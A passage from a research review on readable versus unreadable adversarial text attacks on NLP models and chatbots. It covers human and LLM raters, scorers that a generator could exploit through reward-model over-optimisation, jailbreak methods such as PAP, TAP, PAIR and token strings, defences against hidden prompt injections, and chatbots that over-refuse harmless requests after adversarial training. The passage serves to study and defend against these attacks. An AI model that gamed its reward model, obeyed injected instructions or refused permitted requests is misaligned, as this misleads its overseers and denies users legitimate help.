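Raters also often disagree about how suspicious a sentence is. Three people rated each of 315 sentences, and all three gave the same score for only 43. For 23 sentences, one rater chose 1 and another chose 5. Careless crowdworkers are probably not the main cause, because three native-speaking colleagues of the researchers disagreed slightly more on a smaller sample.

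Disagreement among raters makes each vote less informative. If seven of ten raters prefer A to B, the estimated Bradley–Terry scores differ by log(7/3), or 0.85, with a standard error of 0.69. Ten votes are therefore too few to establish that A is more readable. A reward model can still learn from such votes if it is trained on many pairs with similar faults.

### A scorer that a generator could exploit

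Tonni and colleagues built a scorer that combines a BERT model with 322 numerical features, including grammar checks and ratings from GPT-4. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.52 with the median human rating, compared with 0.40 for their best scorer that used only the text. On a smaller dataset from Morris and colleagues, in which ten people had judged each text, the best text-only scorer reached 0.59. More votes per text may therefore give a clearer signal, but that test had only 36 texts.

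They then made TextFooler reject any candidate with a predicted suspicion above 2.5. With this constraint, it produced "the struggles for power realized with victims and predators" instead of "the intermingled for power waged among victims and predators", which is still odd but much easier to understand. Five raters compared each of 23 pairs, and the majority preferred the constrained version in 18 and the ordinary version in 5. The average suspicion rating fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

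This is encouraging evidence that a score learned from people can improve adversarial text. But the test was small and used only texts that the scorer had rated as suspicious, so almost any other version might have looked better. Tonni and colleagues do not report how much the constraint reduced the attack success rate.

One of the 23 pairs shows how a generator could exploit such a scorer. A reviewer wrote "make chan's action sequences boring", and the constrained search replaced "boring" with "tedium". The scorer scored this ungrammatical version as less suspicious than the original, while raters preferred TextFooler's "uninspiring" by three votes to two.

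With a correlation of 0.52 between predicted scores and human ratings, a text whose predicted score is two standard deviations better than average should be only about one standard deviation better in human ratings. The gap can grow much larger once a generator is trained to optimise the predicted score, a form of reward hacking called reward-model over-optimisation. A KL penalty slows this over-optimisation, and training the reward model on new comparisons of the generator's latest output corrects some of its errors. People who contributed none of the training judgements should rate the final texts.

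### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of texts quickly and cheaply. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), Chiang and Lee asked models how natural and fluent a news title was and, in a separate conversation, whether an attack had preserved its meaning. According to Tonni and colleagues, ChatGPT rated the human-written titles higher on both questions.

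Agreement with people varies widely between studies:

- In *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, the average score from three language models had a correlation of 0.78 with the average from three people. The models agreed with one another more than the people did, which may only mean that they share the same biases.
- In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human consensus on fluency for 73% of 100 texts. The annotators saw the model's score and marked whether they agreed, which may have inflated the result. They agreed with each other only 66% of the time.
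- In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two models rated 320 summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with experts on fluency was −0.42 and −0.11. Crowdworkers did no better, at −0.39.

The negative results may partly come from the instructions, which called for text without formatting problems even though all the summaries were in lower case. The one-sentence film reviews in many adversarial experiments are also in lower case, so a judge needs instructions to ignore capitalisation.

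It helps to test an automatic readability score on text generated to achieve a particular score. *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) generated texts at chosen score levels and had GPT-4o and three student volunteers rate them. Both sets of ratings correlated highly with the score, but the texts came from only 20 prompts.

Language-model judges are more reliable at the extremes of their scoring scale. In *Steering Without Breaking*, annotators accepted 55% of the middle fluency scores and at least 78% of the extreme ones. A judge could therefore discard obvious gibberish and leave doubtful cases to people.

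### The six test sentences

The entries are predictions, because nobody has put these questions to raters or models for all six texts. The reward model is trained on people's choices of the more understandable text. The fluency judge follows a prompt from *SentAttack* (2026) that tells a language model to ignore meaning. The suspicion judge follows the prompt that Tonni and colleagues gave GPT-4.

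| Text | Readability reward model | Fluency judge | Suspicion judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A grates, lanky flick" | Low | Middling | Suspicious |
| "among those peopleg" | Fairly high | Middling | Suspicious |
| "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz bro anderson anderson" | Very low | Very low | Very suspicious |
| "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike" | Uncertain | High | Probably suspicious |
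| "Gargantuan character interaction" | Fairly high | High | Uncertain |
| "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" | Uncertain | High | Uncertain |

The suspicion judge would probably flag "peopleg" because the prompt gives "wok" for "work" as an example that deserves a score of 4 out of 5. A human rater might take "peopleg" for a typo.

GPT-4 also gave a 4 to a genuine review that said a film would "leave everyone else yawning with admiration", because people seldom yawn at what they admire. The words in Chomsky's sentence clash even more, so the judge might wrongly flag it unless it recognises the quotation.

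## Whether readable adversarial examples are more useful

Researchers often add adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to a model's training data in the hope that it will stop making those errors. This is adversarial training, and one argument for making adversarial examples readable is that it should then work better:

1. Unreadable examples lie outside the range of text that the model will meet in use.
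2. The model can therefore fit them by changing its decisions on such text alone, leaving its decisions on real sentences as they were.
3. Readable examples lie among real sentences, so training on them should improve robustness more.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) made this argument with a diagram rather than a measurement in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*. In an invented example of the second step, every adversarial review in the training data contains a non-word such as "peopleg". The model could label all of these reviews correctly by learning to reverse its usual answer whenever a review contains a non-word, without getting any better at reviews that don't.

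### Sampling fluent examples

Zhang and colleagues built a generator that samples texts x with a probability proportional to

π(x) = LM(x) · C(ỹ | x),

where LM(x) is the text's probability under a language model and C(ỹ | x) is the victim's probability for a wrong label ỹ. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio between two texts' values of π:

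1. Move to the next word and propose to replace it, delete it or insert another. Language models reading forwards and backwards pick 30 candidate words in advance.
2. Compute the acceptance probability, α = min(1, [π(x′) · g(x | x′)] / [π(x) · g(x′ | x)]), where g(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x.
3. Accept the edit with probability α, and otherwise keep the current text.
4. Stop when the victim's label changes or after 200 proposals.

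If an edit and its reversal are equally likely proposals, the g terms cancel. Suppose an edit makes the text five times less probable but raises the victim's probability for the wrong label from 0.1 to 0.4. The ratio is 1/5 × 4 = 4/5, so the generator accepts the edit 80% of the time. If the wrong label already had a probability of 0.4, an edit could multiply it by at most 2.5, so with the same fivefold drop in text probability, α could not exceed 50%. The text therefore loses less fluency per edit as the victim gets closer to an error.

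A black-box version uses only the victim model's outputs, while a white-box version also uses the victim's gradients to choose candidates. On SNLI's inference problems, their texts had average perplexities of 359 and 332 respectively, compared with 834 for GeneticAttack. But when three volunteers ranked 20 sets of examples from 1 (most fluent) to 3, the white-box version came last with an average of 2.03, behind GeneticAttack (1.93) and the black-box version (1.80).

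Zhang and colleagues then retrained a film-review classifier with each generator's examples and attacked it again. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Training data | GeneticAttack | Black-box sampler | White-box sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Plus GeneticAttack's examples | 93.8% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Plus black-box examples | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99.7% |
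| Plus white-box examples | 92.4% | 97.5% | 100% |

Retraining on the samplers' examples protected classifiers against GeneticAttack about as well as retraining on GeneticAttack's own examples, while retraining on GeneticAttack's examples gave no protection against the samplers. This fits the argument that readable examples are more useful, but the gains are small, and every retrained classifier still failed in at least 92% of attempts.

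Adding 250 white-box examples to 10,000 SNLI problems raised accuracy on unaltered problems from 58.9% to 60.0%, while adding GeneticAttack's examples gave 58.8%. With 100,000 problems, the two kinds of examples did equally well. People had ranked the white-box texts least fluent, so readability as people judge it can't explain the gain, though low perplexity may have helped. Zhang and colleagues report no accuracy results for the black-box version.

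Some of the labels were probably wrong too, because the generator has no similarity constraint. In one inference problem, a man holds a microphone in front of his mouth, and the generator changed "a male has a device near his mouth" to "a man has a device near his home". The victim model's answer changed from "entailment" to "neutral", which is reasonable. Volunteers confirmed the labels of nearly all the film reviews they checked, but they did not check the inference problems.

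### Loose and tight constraints

Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler with TFAdjusted, a version with thresholds they had tightened to match human judgements. From the same 9,595 one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted produced 825. For each set, they added the examples to the original reviews and trained a BERT classifier five times with different random seeds. On unaltered test reviews, TextFooler's examples lowered average accuracy and TFAdjusted's raised it slightly, though neither effect was large.

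This comparison varied both the quality and the number of adversarial examples. TextFooler's examples made up 43% of the enlarged training set and TFAdjusted's only 8%. A third run with 825 randomly chosen TextFooler examples would have separated the two effects. Wrong labels could also explain the loss of accuracy. In one positive review, TextFooler changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and a classifier trained on this learns to treat "terribly" as praise.

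Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to fool. Robustness varied widely between seeds and even between passes through the data. Jin and colleagues reported that adversarial training improved robustness, while Alzantot and colleagues found no effect. Morris and colleagues suggest that the earlier improvement may have come from training only one model on each dataset and happening to get a robust one.

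### Misspellings as protection against word swaps

Readable examples usually cost more to generate, so it would be convenient if unreadable ones protected equally well. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They trained it on either TextFooler's word swaps, which they class as realistic, or misspellings such as "pKorly executed comedy", which they class as unrealistic. They then attacked it with TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym-substitution method. The table gives the model's accuracy under attack:

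| Texts | Attack | No adversarial training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News | TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News | PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |

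Training on misspelled texts gave between about an eighth and just over half of the improvement that training on TextFooler's examples gave. The improvement was still smaller with four times as many misspelled texts.

The classifier's internal representations suggest why. Misspellings and word swaps moved a text in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.89 for film reviews and 0.92 for tweets, but the misspelled texts covered a smaller area. The misspelled examples therefore missed much of the relevant region, but they did not lie entirely outside it, as the argument for readable examples assumes they do.

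The experiment provides less evidence about readability than its labels suggest. "pKorly executed comedy" is easy to understand, while TextFooler's version, "faintly executed comedy", is unnatural, and about half of TextFooler's outputs contain new grammar errors. Both test attacks also swap words, as TextFooler's training examples do, so the results mainly show that training on the kind of edit the attacker will use helps. Arockiaraj and colleagues likewise raised a classifier's accuracy under their readable triggers from 12% to 48% by training on such triggers.

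Results from outside language processing were mixed. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained software that detects botnets (networks of hijacked computers) on traffic records that no real network could produce, which fully protected it against a realistic attack. Training on unrealistic examples barely helped malware detection.

### Tests on larger language models

Newer experiments compare the effects of several kinds of training text on chatbots. *MixAT* (2025) reports how often attacks drew harmful replies from Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot. Three of the attacks, PAP, TAP and PAIR, reword the request in ordinary language, and a fourth adds an optimised string of tokens. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the chatbot answered.

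| Training examples | PAP | TAP | PAIR | Token strings | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 98.8% |
| Readable rewordings | 2.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 94.0% |
| Token strings | 65.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Altered embeddings | 25.0% | 27.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Rewordings with altered embeddings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 74.0% |

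Training on readable rewordings protected the chatbot well against readable attacks but left it vulnerable to token strings. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, it reduced the success rate of token strings only from 70.0% to 67.5%. Training on token strings seems to have also protected against two of the readable attacks, but that chatbot refused two thirds of the harmless requests, so some of its apparent robustness probably came from refusing requests in general. Each attack figure is based on only 40 requests.

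Training on altered embeddings helped against ordinary sentences, even though most altered embeddings correspond to no text at all. This is evidence against the argument that training on unreadable input changes decisions only on unreadable input. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a partial explanation. For a simplified model, it derives an upper limit on the error under attacks in the input space, and this limit falls as the changes to the embeddings during training get larger.

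However, altered embeddings don't always help. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to ignore instructions hidden in material it retrieves. They tried altered embeddings in six configurations, and none beat training on a fixed set of readable templates. The hidden instructions succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases after training with altered embeddings, compared with 1.8% after training on the templates.

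Training on readable instructions worked better when a search optimised them against the model during training. Three attacks left out of training succeeded 85% to 95% of the time after training on the templates and 24% to 32% after training on the optimised instructions. Both sets were readable, so the improvement came from how well the examples exploited the model's weaknesses. With Chen and colleagues' new training objective, the optimised instructions also reduced the success rate of unreadable token strings from 15.4% to 5.8%.

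Tamber and colleagues found that training on some kinds of unreadable text protects models better than training on readable text, even against natural-looking attacks. They trained models that score chatbot answers, then attacked them with word swaps proposed by a masked language model. On average, the attack needed 49 steps before adversarial training, 61 after training on paraphrases, 71 after training on scrambled characters and words, and 76 after training on gradient-guided token swaps. It still succeeded at least 96% of the time. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, not chosen to mislead the model, so they may have been too easy to teach it much.

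Training on the unreadable examples did little or no harm to performance on normal text. After training on scrambled text, average performance went from 57.0 to 57.4 for search models, from 61.5 to 62.1 for re-ranking models and from 63.3 to 63.0 for answer-scoring models. The loss of accuracy that Morris and colleagues saw is therefore not inevitable. One likely reason for the difference is that Tamber and colleagues only penalised the model for scoring an altered text higher than its original, rather than giving altered texts fixed labels.

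Some character-level attacks are hard to defend against with adversarial training. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026), this training helped most against word swaps and paraphrases, but attacks on diacritics (the marks around Arabic letters) and on the text's visual appearance remained highly effective.

### The case for keeping unreadable examples

Unreadable text can reach a model unless a person or a filter stops it. Chen and colleagues leave token strings out of their main tests partly because a perplexity filter can catch them, which is sensible if the system has such a filter. If it doesn't, a developer who tests only readable attacks can badly overestimate its robustness, as would have happened with the Zephyr chatbot trained on rewordings.

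Unreadable text also isn't meaningless to a language model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled strings from which two small models could reconstruct an ordinary passage. They then gave the strings to five other models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions about the content:

| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple mathematics problems |
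|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |

The models evidently extracted much of the content from text that people can't read. Training them on such text could therefore affect how they handle normal text.

Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions paired with readable answers. These models won 49.7% of comparisons against models trained on the readable versions, practically a tie. But the models may have learned mostly from the answers. On one commonsense test, Llama-3-8B scored 58% after training on garbled instructions, 53% after training on readable ones and 60% after training on empty ones.

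Other work suggests that models process garbled prompts differently from normal ones, which gives some support to the idea of a separate region. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) describes a prompt containing "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" that worked better than a sensible English prompt at getting a model to name a place's continent. The paper finds that the model processes such prompts differently from human-written ones at every stage, and infers that it has developed a distinct pathway for them. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) finds that garbled prompts are more predictable than random tokens and may contain words related to the desired output. A search that allowed only fluent text would have missed these prompts.

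### Which requirements each purpose needs

Researchers use adversarial examples to measure robustness, to train models and to understand how models work. Each use needs different constraints, and measurement needs different ones for ordinary errors and for attacks:

| Purpose | Grammar and fluency | Preserved meaning | Non-suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring errors on ordinary text | Similar to users' own writing | Enough to keep the label correct | Not needed |
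| Measuring resistance to attack | Only if a filter or reader requires it | Whatever the attacker must convey | Only if a person reads the text |
| Training | Varied, to match expected inputs | Enough to keep the label correct | Not needed |
| Understanding a model | Optional | Not needed | Not needed |

Fluent text is a good starting point for measuring ordinary errors. *FLUKE* (2025), a framework for testing robustness, finds that linguistically valid changes expose failures more often on average than corrupted text does. Exceptions include finding names in a text, where capital letters matter. For measuring resistance to attack, it makes sense to report results for readable and unreadable attacks separately, because an average could hide a weakness to one of them.

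For training, a correct label matters more than good grammar, so "peopleg" is acceptable and the motorbike sentence is not. Variety also helps. In *MixAT*, adding some token strings to the combined method reduced the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 15.0% to 7.5%, but also reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 74.0% to 56.4%.

Searching for adversarial examples both with and without a fluency penalty is worthwhile when the goal is to understand a model. Fluent examples are easier to interpret, but unrestricted ones can expose cues that no normal sentence would isolate, such as the office words that fooled Wong's spam filter.
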